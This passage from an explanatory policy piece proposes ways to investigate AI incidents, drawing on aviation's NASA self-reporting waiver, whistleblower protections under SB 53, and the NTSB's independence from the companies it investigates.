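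The US aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it to NASA's reporting scheme within ten days. This encourages pilots to report slips, but the waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents. A scheme for AI agents could protect people who report near misses in the same way.

Employees also need protection from their employers. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argues that recent firings at OpenAI show the danger of relying on companies to police themselves. He helps AI whistleblowers, so he has a clear position on the issue. SB 53 prohibits retaliation for certain reports about serious dangers and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. But it mainly protects frontier developers' employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so it would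 not cover Ruth or many engineers at the laboratories.

Outside investigators can find things that a company's lawyers would prefer to leave out, but this depends heavily on who sets the terms of the investigation. METR and Redwood needed OpenAI's permission to investigate the Hugging Face attack, whereas the NTSB didn't need Uber's permission to investigate its crash. US law also bars people from using the NTSB's conclusions about a crash as evidence in lawsuits for damages, although they can still use much of the factual evidence. This lets investigators explain what went wrong without deciding who pays, and injured people can still sue.
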